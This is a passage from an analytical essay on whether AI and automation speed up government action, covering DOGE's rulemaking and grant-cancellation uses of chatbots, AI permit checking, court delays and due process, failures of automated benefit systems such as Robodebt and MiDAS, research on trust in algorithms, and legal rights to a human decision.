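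DOGE claimed that SweetREX would cut rulemaking time by at least 90%. If that meant elapsed time, the 510-day process above would take at most 51 days, less than its comment period alone. DOGE also estimated that the tool could analyze more than 100,000 comments in 2.4 hours, and that human reviewers would need 36. If the 36 hours are total working time, reviewers would have about 1.3 seconds for each comment. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that reviewing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department was trying to issue quickly. If its summaries are accurate, the tool might therefore save more time than DOGE claimed. But judging by the 36-hour estimate, DOGE didn't seem to know how agencies handle comments.

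The government's published deregulation figures are far from the target. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found that only 218 of the 646 deregulatory actions the administration reported for its first eight months changed the Code of Federal Regulations. Most of those 218 removed obsolete text. The Department of Agriculture, for example, cut tobacco rules for programs that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier. We can't compare 218 actions directly with 100,000 rules, because one action can delete many sections, and the figures don't show where agencies used AI. But Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Actions to Slash Red Tape Fall Short of Early Promises* (2026) also found that the administration had eliminated only a handful of major rules after more than a year.

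The other 428 actions concerned guidance, policy letters and internal documents, which agencies can usually withdraw without asking for comments. The government made most of its quick progress on actions like these. The GW center adds a reason why AI may not help much with the rest. Some companies want to keep rules they complain about, because the cost of complying keeps out new competitors. Officials have to overcome that opposition to delete such a rule, even if AI helps them find it and draft its repeal quickly.

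A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop it was unclear whether HUD had written or repealed any rule because of SweetREX. HUD's inventory of AI uses doesn't list the tool.

Other governments have announced similar plans. The United Arab Emirates set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office in April 2025 and forecast that AI could speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. That may be more realistic there than in Washington, because the country has no parliament that can block a law, so drafting may take up more of the total time. In the US state of Virginia, then-governor Glenn Youngkin ordered an AI review of regulations in July 2025 to find text that was redundant or contradicted state law. His administration said it had already cut regulatory requirements by more than a quarter, so the new review can't have caused that reduction.

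### When haste leads to a lawsuit

An agency that saves time writing a rule can lose that time if the rule is challenged in court. Judges expect an agency to explain its decision and address the evidence against it. In February 2026, a federal court set aside a Federal Trade Commission rule on mergers because the agency hadn't shown that the benefits reasonably outweighed the costs, or adequately explained why it rejected cheaper alternatives. The Department of Transportation lost a case over its attempt to end an agreement that New York needed for its congestion charge. According to The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026), the judge found that the department had not engaged with the record and had offered only "conclusory statements". Neither decision was based on the use of AI. But a language model can easily produce pages of confident conclusions, and if officials don't add the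 reasoning, their rules will be open to the same objection.

Whether haste pays depends on how much it adds to the risk of losing:

break-even increase in risk = time saved by haste / time lost if a court strikes the rule down

In the example above, AI saves 240 days. Suppose that losing in court delays the agency by 800 days, including the lawsuit and the work of starting again. Using AI then saves time on average as long as it raises the risk of losing by less than 240/800, or 30 percentage points. If the risk rises from 20% to 40%, the agency still gets a valid rule sooner on average, but if it rises to 60%, careful drafting would have been faster.

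Officials may also care more about the number of rules than about the quality of each one. Zerzan told his colleagues that they were "flooding the zone". An agency that issues 50 hasty rules and loses 20 of them in court still has 30 in force, which may be more than it would have finished otherwise. A rule usually applies until a court suspends it or strikes it down, so people may have to live with an unlawful rule in the meantime. The threat of a lawsuit therefore deters an agency much less if it wants many quick changes than if it wants one rule to last.

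The court ruling most directly relevant to AI in such decisions concerns grants, not regulations. In early April 2025, the government canceled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship and museums. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge McMahon (2026) calls this the largest mass termination of grants in the agency's history and puts the grants' value at over $100 million.

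According to Ascher, two DOGE employees fed descriptions of the grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum because the museum wanted to create an "inclusive" experience, and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the massacre had affected Black civil rights. DOGE used the answers as its grounds for canceling the grants.

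In May 2026, the court ruled for the grant recipients. ACLS (2026), a federation of scholarly societies that brought one of the cases, reports that the court found the cancellations violated the First Amendment and equal protection and lacked statutory authority. Using a chatbot wasn't unlawful in itself. The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had merely provided context, but the court held that the classifications were the government's own because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the results. DOGE had also stated its motive in the prompt, which gave the plaintiffs unusually clear evidence of it.

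By the same reasoning, an agency would probably be responsible for whatever Gemini writes in its rules. But a regulation goes through public comment and other steps that these grants did not, and someone might have pointed out the whaling museum before the money stopped. Instead, the recipients waited 13 months for a judgment.

### Why permit applications go back and forth

City building departments offer better evidence that AI can shorten the total time a permit takes. They use AI more to check whether an application is ready for a decision than to make the decision. When a reviewer finds that a drawing is missing, the applicant has to add it, resubmit the file and wait in the queue again, so an omission that takes ten minutes to fix can delay a permit by weeks. Returned files also take up reviewers' time, which lengthens the queue for everyone else.

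Denver accepts about 37% of applications in the first round and wants to raise this to 80%, according to Sequeira in *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*. In March 2026, the city approved a five-year contract worth about $4.6 million for CivCheck, a program that looks for missing documents and errors before the applicant submits the plans. PlanAssist helps the planning officer after submission. Human reviewers still evaluate the final plans in Denver, too.

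If an application has the same chance p of passing in every round, it needs 1/p rounds on average. Raising that chance from 37% to 80% would cut the average from 2.7 rounds to 1.25, so Denver would need fewer than half as many reviews for the same number of permits. The saving would probably be somewhat smaller, because corrected applications should have a better chance of passing than new ones.

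The 80% figure is a goal, and Denver had already sped up permitting without CivCheck. PYMNTS's *AI Tackles the Paperwork Problem Blocking America’s Housing Permits* (2026) reports that the city had cut the time it holds applications for houses and duplexes by roughly 45% since 2023. The city had also promised to decide within 180 days or refund up to $10,000 in fees. But the planning department cut 59 budgeted positions for 2026, leaving 251. If Denver uses the time saved to manage with fewer staff, applicants may not notice much difference.

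Honolulu has actual results, which Sequeira reports using figures from the city and CivCheck. The average number of review rounds for small residential projects fell from 3.4 to 1.4. Applications that had gone through CivCheck needed 7.7 corrections on average, compared with 23.5 for the others. The average time an applicant spent in the process fell from 73 days to 32.5.

An independent check by the newspaper Honolulu Civil Beat also found an improvement, though a smaller one. The median wait for a new building permit was 2.5 months between August and April, 40% less than a year earlier. CivCheck can't explain all of that drop, because Honolulu introduced a new online permit system in the same overhaul and, according to PYMNTS, didn't launch CivCheck for residential applications until December. Applicants who use the program may also be better prepared than those who don't. Even so, the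 large fall in the number of rounds is what one would expect if the tool works, and it plausibly accounts for much of the time saved.

In Seattle's trial, CivCheck was right in 87% of its checks for completeness and 92% of its checks on design rules. Its mistakes do limited harm as long as a person reviews the plans afterwards, because an error it misses leads to the same correction round as before. They would matter much more if the city let the program issue permits. Seattle found that the tool halved the days needed for intake and cut correction rounds by 35%, but the city decided it wasn't ready to adopt the tool fully.

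Honolulu's planning director says that applicants account for at least half of the review time. CivCheck can flag a missing drawing, but the architect still has to produce it. The director also wants human reviewers to handle projects that meet the written requirements but have unusual sites or affect the neighborhood. If simple applications no longer need repeated reviews, reviewers will have more time for these projects.

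Faster approval could also increase how much gets built. Sequeira cites an August 2026 paper in the Journal of Urban Economics, which estimated that cutting approval times for apartment buildings in Los Angeles by 25% could have raised the rate of housing production by almost 24%. Part of this effect comes from projects that developers would start only if they expected a quicker answer.

In nuclear licensing, expert review is a larger part of the work. Basia Sall, deputy chief AI officer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says that AI has cut months off the agency's review times (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). This is plausible for applications full of technical documents that staff have to search and compare, but Sall is reporting on her own program. A convincing test would compare review times and the number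 of safety questions reviewers raised for similar reactor designs reviewed with and without AI. Congress has also changed the licensing rules, which will make that comparison harder.

### When Congress shortens the process

Legislatures can remove some delays that software cannot. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. AP's *House Passes Bill Speeding Permitting Review for Energy and Infrastructure* (2025) cites a study that found these reviews often run to nearly 600 pages and take nearly five years.

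In 2023, Congress limited shorter environmental reviews to one year and full ones to two. Roll Call's *Debt measure alters environmental law, but less than GOP hoped* (2023) reports that applicants also gained the right to help prepare the reviews and to sue if an agency missed its deadline. The Biden White House defended the deal by pointing out that it didn't shorten the time opponents had to sue, make it harder for them to bring a case, or take away the courts' power to stop a project.

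Those protections lasted three years, until President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on December 3, 2026. According to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*, the law shortens the time for environmental challenges, limits who can sue and reduces courts' ability to block construction. The White House gave building data centers for AI as one of its reasons. AI can therefore shorten legal procedures even when it isn't used in them, because governments want more AI.

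The permitting reform law Trump signed is strong evidence against treating legal delay as permanent. But CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* describes years of negotiations, and most Democrats still voted against the law. A coalition of labor unions, clean energy companies and fossil fuel groups supported it, while many environmental groups and Native American tribes opposed it. A procedure that fewer powerful groups oppose might last much longer. Presidents can act faster by changing environmental rules themselves, as Trump did in 2020, but the next administration can reverse the changes, as Biden's soon began to do.

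The law's effect on actual projects isn't known yet, and shorter deadlines don't give agencies the staff to meet them. The Federation of American Scientists' *BAAJA Assumes a Government We Haven’t Built Yet (But Should)* (2026) also notes that the law provides for deadlines, penalties and a public tracker for how quickly agencies finish their reviews, but very little to check whether their decisions were good. An agency under this pressure could use AI to study a project more thoroughly in the same time, or to produce an acceptable-looking review and approve whatever the developer proposed, and the tracker would show the same success either way.

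Mistakes in such a review will also be harder to correct. Opponents have less time to find an error and go to court, and CBS News reports that the law prevents future administrations from revoking permits granted under earlier presidents.

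## Courts and due process

A lawsuit slows an institution down only if the institution has to wait for the outcome. A hearing that an agency must hold before it acts delays the action, but if the hearing comes afterwards, the agency acts at once and the person affected waits for a remedy.

Suppose a welfare agency's software recommends ending benefits for 10,000 families, a fifth of them object, and the agency can hold 500 hearings a week. The 2,000 hearings would take four weeks. If payments continue until each hearing, the agency pays some families who no longer qualify. If payments stop first, families who do qualify go without benefits for up to four weeks. If faster software recommends 100,000 cuts, and the share of families who object and the number of weekly hearings stay the same, the hearings would take 40 weeks.

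### When the hearing has to come first

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and benefits count as property for people who qualify for them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court considered how New York City ended welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified discussed it with them and then asked a supervisor to end the aid. The recipient had seven days to request a review in writing. If a higher official agreed with the supervisor, payments stopped immediately, and a full hearing came only later.

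The court ruled that the city had to hold a hearing before stopping aid, because otherwise an eligible person could lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". The hearing didn't have to be a full trial, but the city had to tell recipients why it was stopping their aid and let them present their case in person, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. An impartial official then had to base the decision on the evidence from the hearing and give reasons for it.

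Six years later, the court declined to extend this rule to disability benefits. George Eldridge had received them since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire, the state agency consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, and it concluded that he was no longer disabled. He could reply in writing before his payments stopped, but he could get a hearing only afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out three factors for deciding how much process the government owes someone:

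1. how much the person stands to lose
2. how likely the existing procedure is to get the decision wrong, and how much another safeguard would help
3. what that safeguard would cost the government, including the administrative burden

The Court ruled against Eldridge on all three factors. Disability benefits didn't depend on financial need, medical reports seemed fairly reliable evidence, and hearings for everyone would be expensive. He would also receive back pay if he eventually won, but that couldn't undo the harm done while he waited. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that the family had meanwhile lost its home to foreclosure and that creditors had taken the furniture, so Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

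When AI cuts a benefit, the first of the three factors depends on the benefit, and people losing subsistence payments would still have the strongest claim to a prior hearing. The second depends on how often the system is wrong and whether a hearing would catch its mistakes. Automation could raise or lower the third, the government's burden. The money saved on casework could pay for hearings, but automation can also produce so many cuts at once that hearings become a heavy burden.

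Courts don't reduce the test to a calculation, but a rough one shows why the error rate matters so much. An extra safeguard is worth its cost if:

errors prevented per case × harm per error > cost per case

Suppose a wrongful cut does $4,000 of harm, a hearing costs $300, and hearings catch half of all errors. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, a hearing prevents $200 of harm on average, less than its cost. If the error rate is 30%, it prevents $600. An agency that underestimates its error rate will therefore tend to conclude that hearings before a cut are a waste of money.

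### How long courts take

In the year to June 30, 2026, the median civil case in the US federal trial courts ended 6.9 months after it was filed, according to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* (2026). Many civil cases end in a settlement or dismissal. For those that went to trial, the median time from filing to trial was 33.7 months nationally and 66.4 months in the District of Columbia, where many people sue federal agencies. About 125,000 civil cases, or 26% of those pending, were more than three years old.

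The overall median is a poor guide to whether courts are getting faster. It was 22.5 months a year earlier, but in that year the number of pending cases over three years old fell by more than half. Closing so many old cases probably raised the median, even though it reduced the backlog. The trial figures can mislead too, because judges often decide challenges to government actions on written evidence, without a trial. The recipients of the canceled humanities grants got their judgment this way after 13 months.

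The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had 80,829 open cases on June 30, 2026, more than twice the 38,341 at the end of 2019, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026). The court completed 27,837 cases in the three months to June 30, so the backlog equals almost nine months of work at that pace. But more than 22,000 cases had already been open for over a year at the end of March, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Court backlog figures show ongoing challenges* (2026). *Crown court backlog hits record 80,000 as system 'on brink of collapse'* (Elliott, 2026) reports that 29 trials had dates as late as 2030.

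More judges alone won't clear such a backlog, because a trial also needs the jury, lawyers, defendant and witnesses on the same day. In the second quarter of 2026, only 44% of Crown Court trials went ahead as planned. Another 31% became unnecessary, for instance because the defendant pleaded guilty, and the court postponed the remaining 25%. AI could help lawyers prepare, but AI-written filings could also give courts more to read.

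The Crown Court's delays hold back the state, because it can't punish defendants until a court convicts them, although some wait in jail. Victims wait too. But when someone sues over a benefit the government has already stopped, a slow court doesn't hold the government back.

### Stopping an action within days

Courts can act much faster when waiting would cause serious harm. In US federal courts, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days or hours, sometimes before hearing from the other side. An order issued without hearing from the other side normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it. A preliminary injunction requires notice and usually a hearing, but it can last until the case ends.

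To get a preliminary injunction, plaintiffs must show that they will probably win and that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. Losing money usually doesn't count as irreparable because the other side can repay it, so people who lose benefits may have to show that they will lose their home or go without medicine before the case is decided.

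The birthright citizenship case shows how quickly courts can act. On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered the government to stop recognizing some children born in the United States as citizens, including those whose parents were in the country illegally. Three days later, a federal judge temporarily blocked the order, calling it "blatantly unconstitutional", according to Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Blocking Trump Birthright Citizen Attack a 'Real Relief'*. The order covered only children born at least 30 days after Trump signed it, so the judge blocked it before it applied to anyone.

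Other judges then issued universal injunctions, which protected everyone in the country, including people who had not sued. In June 2025, the U.S. Supreme Court ended most such injunctions in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* Notice & Comment's *What Trump v. CASA Means for the Future of Universal Relief* explains that six of the nine justices thought Congress had probably never given courts the power to issue them. Judges may still give plaintiffs complete relief, even if that incidentally helps others. The Court did not decide then whether the citizenship order was lawful.

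The ruling could matter a great deal for automated benefit cuts. If a federal agency's software wrongly cuts off 40,000 people and ten of them win an injunction, the agency may have to restore payments only to those ten. The others can still join a class action, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. The citizenship case took this route within two weeks of the ruling, when a New Hampshire court provisionally recognized a nationwide class of affected children and blocked the order for all of them, according to IBTimes UK's *14th Amendment Guarantees Birthright Protection as Supreme Court Crushes Trump Ban* (2026). The *CASA* ruling also left open whether courts can set aside an agency's rule for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act.

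Class actions may work well against simple automation, because one faulty formula affects everyone in the same way. They could be harder to bring against an AI system that assesses each file separately, since the agency can argue that every mistake is different.

The Supreme Court struck down Trump's birthright citizenship order on June 30, 2026, more than 17 months after he signed it. CBS News' *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, striking down Trump's order* reports that six justices found it unlawful, five of them on constitutional grounds. The delay did much less harm than it might have because injunctions kept the order from taking effect.

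### Three automated systems that courts stopped late

Three government systems for finding fraud or overpayments show what happens when nobody gets such an order in time. All were much simpler than current AI. Michigan's unemployment agency used MiDAS, which compared records and applied fixed rules. Australia's Robodebt used basic arithmetic. The Dutch tax authority used a statistical model trained on past cases to select childcare-benefit claims for checking, but officials made the decisions.

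| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decisions | October 2013 | July 2015, mostly automated from 2016 | Risk model in use from 2013 |
| Halt | August 2015 | November 2019 | October 2019 for the harshest repayment rule, July 2020 for the model |
| Time to halt | 22 months | 52 months | About 7 years for the model |
| Repayment or compensation | Refunds in 2017, $20 million settlement in 2022 | Refunds from 2020, settlements in 2021 and 2025 | General offer of €30,000 per family from December 2020 |
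| People affected | About 40,000 automated fraud findings | About 433,000 people with invalid debts | More than 40,000 parents recognized as victims |
| Known errors | 85% of automated findings wrong | No legal basis for debts that rested only on averaging | No overall error rate |

Robodebt took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 two-week periods. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The formula made it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every two weeks, including after she lost her job, so the government told her to repay some of her benefits. She then had to find old payslips to prove that she owed nothing. MiDAS sometimes spread earnings in a similar way.

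Michigan's system went further and accused people of fraud. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people had stopped checking, and it treated a failure to reply within ten days as grounds for a fraud finding. The state demanded repayment of the benefits plus penalties of up to four times that amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds. An early state review of 22,427 automated findings found that 93% were wrong, and the completed review found that 85% were. When an employee had been involved, 44% of findings were still wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but human involvement clearly didn't make the findings reliable.

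In the Netherlands, the risk model gave some applicants a higher score partly because they weren't Dutch citizens, which the country's data protection authority later found unlawful and discriminatory. The repayment rules, which better software wouldn't have fixed, made any suspicion far more damaging. If parents couldn't prove they had paid a small part of their childcare costs, officials often demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could mean tens of thousands of euros.

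People in all three places could appeal, and some did. In 2017, Australian tribunal members began rejecting debts based on averaging. The government didn't appeal those decisions, and the tribunal didn't publish them, so each one helped only the person who brought the case. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government canceled it, which left the judge nothing to decide. The government also dropped the debt of a second claimant, Deanna Amato, but she continued her case. In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and it conceded her case eight days later.

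Michigan stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings four months after claimants and a trade union sued, before any judge had ruled on their case. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the highest administrative court for years upheld the all-or-nothing repayments demanded from parents. It changed its position only in October 2019, after journalists and members of parliament had exposed the affair. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

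Compensation took longer still. Michigan refunded money in 2017, but the claimants' case for damages went to the state's supreme court twice, and a judge did not give their settlement final approval until January 2024, more than eight years after the halt. Australia began refunds within a year of stopping Robodebt, but refunds couldn't repair all the harm. The mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry.

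### Is due process a durable brake?

Due process is an unusually durable legal requirement in the United States because it is in the Constitution. Congress can shorten the deadline for suing over a pipeline, as it did in 2026, but it can't repeal due process with an ordinary law. Some countries also give people a statutory right to a human decision, though a legislature can change that more easily.

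But a right to due process can last and still do little to slow the government. Under *Mathews*, the government can act before holding a hearing in many cases, and even a right to a prior hearing does little for someone who never sees the notice. Due process also protects people mainly against decisions about their own case, so a legislature that lowers a benefit for everyone doesn't have to give each recipient a hearing.

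Of the three systems, only MiDAS was subject to the US Constitution, so Robodebt and the Dutch affair don't test *Goldberg* directly, but they do test the broader idea that people can rely on courts to stop unlawful automation. Australian newspapers were reporting false debts by January 2017, but the government took almost three more years to stop. Most of the delay in the correction window came from deciding on a remedy (C), not from detecting the problem (D). AI adjudication might shorten that stage, but only if the government accepted the result and applied it to everyone in the same position.

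Defenders of the courts can reasonably object that these three cases are famous failures, so they can't show how often courts restrain agencies. Courts do much of their work by deterrence, when an agency's lawyers warn that a plan would lose and officials drop it. Dropped plans don't become scandals, and nobody has a good count of them. But Robodebt shows that deterrence can also fail. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful without new legislation, and the government went ahead anyway.

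Courts can grant emergency relief quickly, but not in time to help people who learn of a decision only after it takes effect. Trump's citizenship order came before a judge within three days. But he had announced it publicly, the objection to it was purely legal, states and campaign groups had lawyers ready to sue, and the order would not take effect for 30 days. Some people in Michigan did not learn that the state had accused them of fraud until it took their tax refunds. Even if a judge had acted three days after they sued, the state would already have taken the money.

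## Trust in machines and the right to a human decision

Courts often step in only after a decision has taken effect. Distrust and legal requirements can slow the use of AI earlier, because people may refuse to let a machine decide, and a law may require a person to make or check the decision. Distrust can fade as people get used to AI, but a legal requirement lasts until a legislature changes it. The requirement protects people only if the person checking the decision is willing to disagree with the machine.

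### Avoiding algorithms and preferring them

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to act as business-school admissions officers and forecast how well real past applicants had done, using data such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Some participants first saw how accurate the model had been, some saw how accurate they had been themselves, some saw both, and some saw neither. Each then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

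People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in this task, and 90–97% larger in another one about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had watched it outperform them. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, while seeing a person's larger mistakes lowered confidence in the person in only one.

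Dietvorst and colleagues found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people are much more willing to use a model if they can adjust its forecasts slightly. Only 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% did when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers later cut the permitted adjustment to 2 points, and 68% still chose the model, compared with 47% of those who couldn't change anything.

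Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, got what looks like the opposite result. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the truth, but some participants read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved toward it:

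weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the algorithm's advice, and 30% of the way toward the same advice from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 on the algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's. In another experiment, where participants staked a bonus on an estimate, 88% chose an algorithm's over another participant's, and 66% chose an algorithm's over their own. National security professionals gave algorithms' advice less weight than the public did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

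The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake. People seem to start with a fair amount of trust and lose it when they see errors. Distrust therefore does little to slow the use of systems whose errors stay hidden.

### Trust in chatbots

Unlike a statistical model, a chatbot can argue for its answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a reliable AI assistant 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable assistant 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. In a separate comparison, participants followed AI advisors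 83% of the time and human advisors 65%.

Other experiments had similar results. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied "cognitive surrender" using a chatbot that secretly gave some wrong answers. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), consulting the chatbot raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a test with a model that usually got the questions wrong. People who could use the model got 9% right, compared with 27% without it. Paying them for correct answers raised their score only to 16%.

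People can trust a chatbot without acting on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of a £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. Participants rated ChatGPT as more trustworthy than human advisors, but average donations didn't differ significantly between those who talked to the chatbot, to a person or to nobody. Because the human and AI advisors suggested almost the same amounts, the experiment couldn't show much about whose advice people follow.

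People are more reluctant when researchers ask whether AI should do a job at all. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from over 76,000 people and found a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, which means a typical person judging AI is less favorable than about 58% of those judging the alternative. The aversion was close to zero in the most recent years, but larger in areas such as transportation and public safety. A second meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covers more than 160 studies. It found that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a person and the task doesn't need personal treatment, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*.

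Recent evidence on balance suggests that people trust AI too much when they ask it for advice, but are still reluctant, though less than before, to have it make personal decisions about them. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency among the causes of algorithm aversion, so some people may want a human decision even if it is less accurate.

But those people often don't choose the system. In MIT Sloan's example, a recruiter may see screening résumés as an impersonal task that AI does better, while the applicants consider it very personal. Someone claiming a disability benefit can't switch governments the way a customer who dislikes a bank's AI can try another bank, so for people in that position the law matters more than public opinion.

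### When the law requires a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing an online loan application. An organization may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. In cases based on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

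In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the rule harder to avoid. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that predicted whether the person would repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By this reasoning, the rule depends on what determines the outcome in practice, so it still applies when an employee makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score.

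In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the change would abandon the general prohibition with its limited exceptions. National governments then discussed a new draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that this draft appeared to drop the change to Article 22. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) said the AI and privacy halves of the package had "diverged sharply", with a provisional agreement on the AI half. The existing Article 22 remains in force unless Parliament and the Council agree to change it.

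The UK has already loosened its version of the right to a human decision. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organizations can make significant decisions without a person in many more cases, as long as they inform the people affected and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The act treats a decision as fully automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a token signature shouldn't be enough to make it a human decision.

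The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI, including many systems for hiring, credit and public benefits, so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The organizations that use it must assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. With few exceptions, the act doesn't require these people to approve each decision.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed in May to postpone them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2, 2028.

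California's legislature passed the No Robo Bosses Act in 2026. The act would bar employers from firing or disciplining anyone based solely on an AI system, according to the California State Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026). If the system was the main evaluator, a person would have to review and corroborate the decision. Governor Newsom vetoed a 2025 version as overly broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). He had until September 30 to sign or veto the new bill, and California Employment Law Report's *2027's potential new employment laws are sitting on Governor Newsom's desk* (2026) explains that bills he signed take effect on January 1, 2027, unless they specify otherwise.

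The rules differ in when the person gets involved, which determines whether they slow the institution.

| Rule | When a person gets involved | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, general prohibition | Before the decision | The institution waits |
| GDPR exceptions for contracts and consent, and the UK act for most data | Afterwards, if the affected person asks | The decision can take effect at once, and that person waits |
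| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | While the system is in use | Depends on how the organization arranges oversight |
| California's bill | Before a firing or other discipline based mainly on AI | The employer waits |

### What a reviewer can do in 72 seconds

Suppose an agency's AI system drafts 400 decisions a day, and one person has to sign all of them. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 72 seconds per case. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, she can finish only 48 a day. The other 352 join a queue, and after a five-day week the backlog equals about 37 days of her work. To keep up, the agency needs nine reviewers.

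Human sign-off therefore takes either time or money if reviewers do it properly, though careless review is quicker and cheaper. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account.

More time helps only if the reviewer improves the decisions. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct drafts that she wrongly overturns. Review makes decisions more accurate if:

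e × c > (1 − e) × f

If 5% of the 400 drafts are wrong and she catches half of them, she corrects 10. If she also overturns 3% of the 380 correct drafts, she adds about 11 new errors, so her review makes the agency slightly less accurate. Dietvorst's experiments suggest this can happen, since people often preferred their own forecasts to the model's more accurate ones.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, of accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists got about 80% of answers right when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

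Human reviewers sometimes notice when software is wrong. A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used software to estimate the risk to children, and a fault made it display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff also had other information about the family, so they could recognize a score that didn't fit. An official who sees only the AI's summary of a case has no other information to check it against.

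A high acceptance rate, like the one reported for PlanAssist, can't show whether reviewers are catching errors. To find that out, a council would need to know how often its planning officers changed reports that were wrong.

### Green's critique and the replies to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable. They also allow a government to blame the person overseeing a system for the system's flaws. Michigan's fraud findings, which were often wrong even when an employee had been involved, support his argument. So does the experiment with the 2-point adjustment, which shows that people can feel much better about a system after gaining almost no influence over it.

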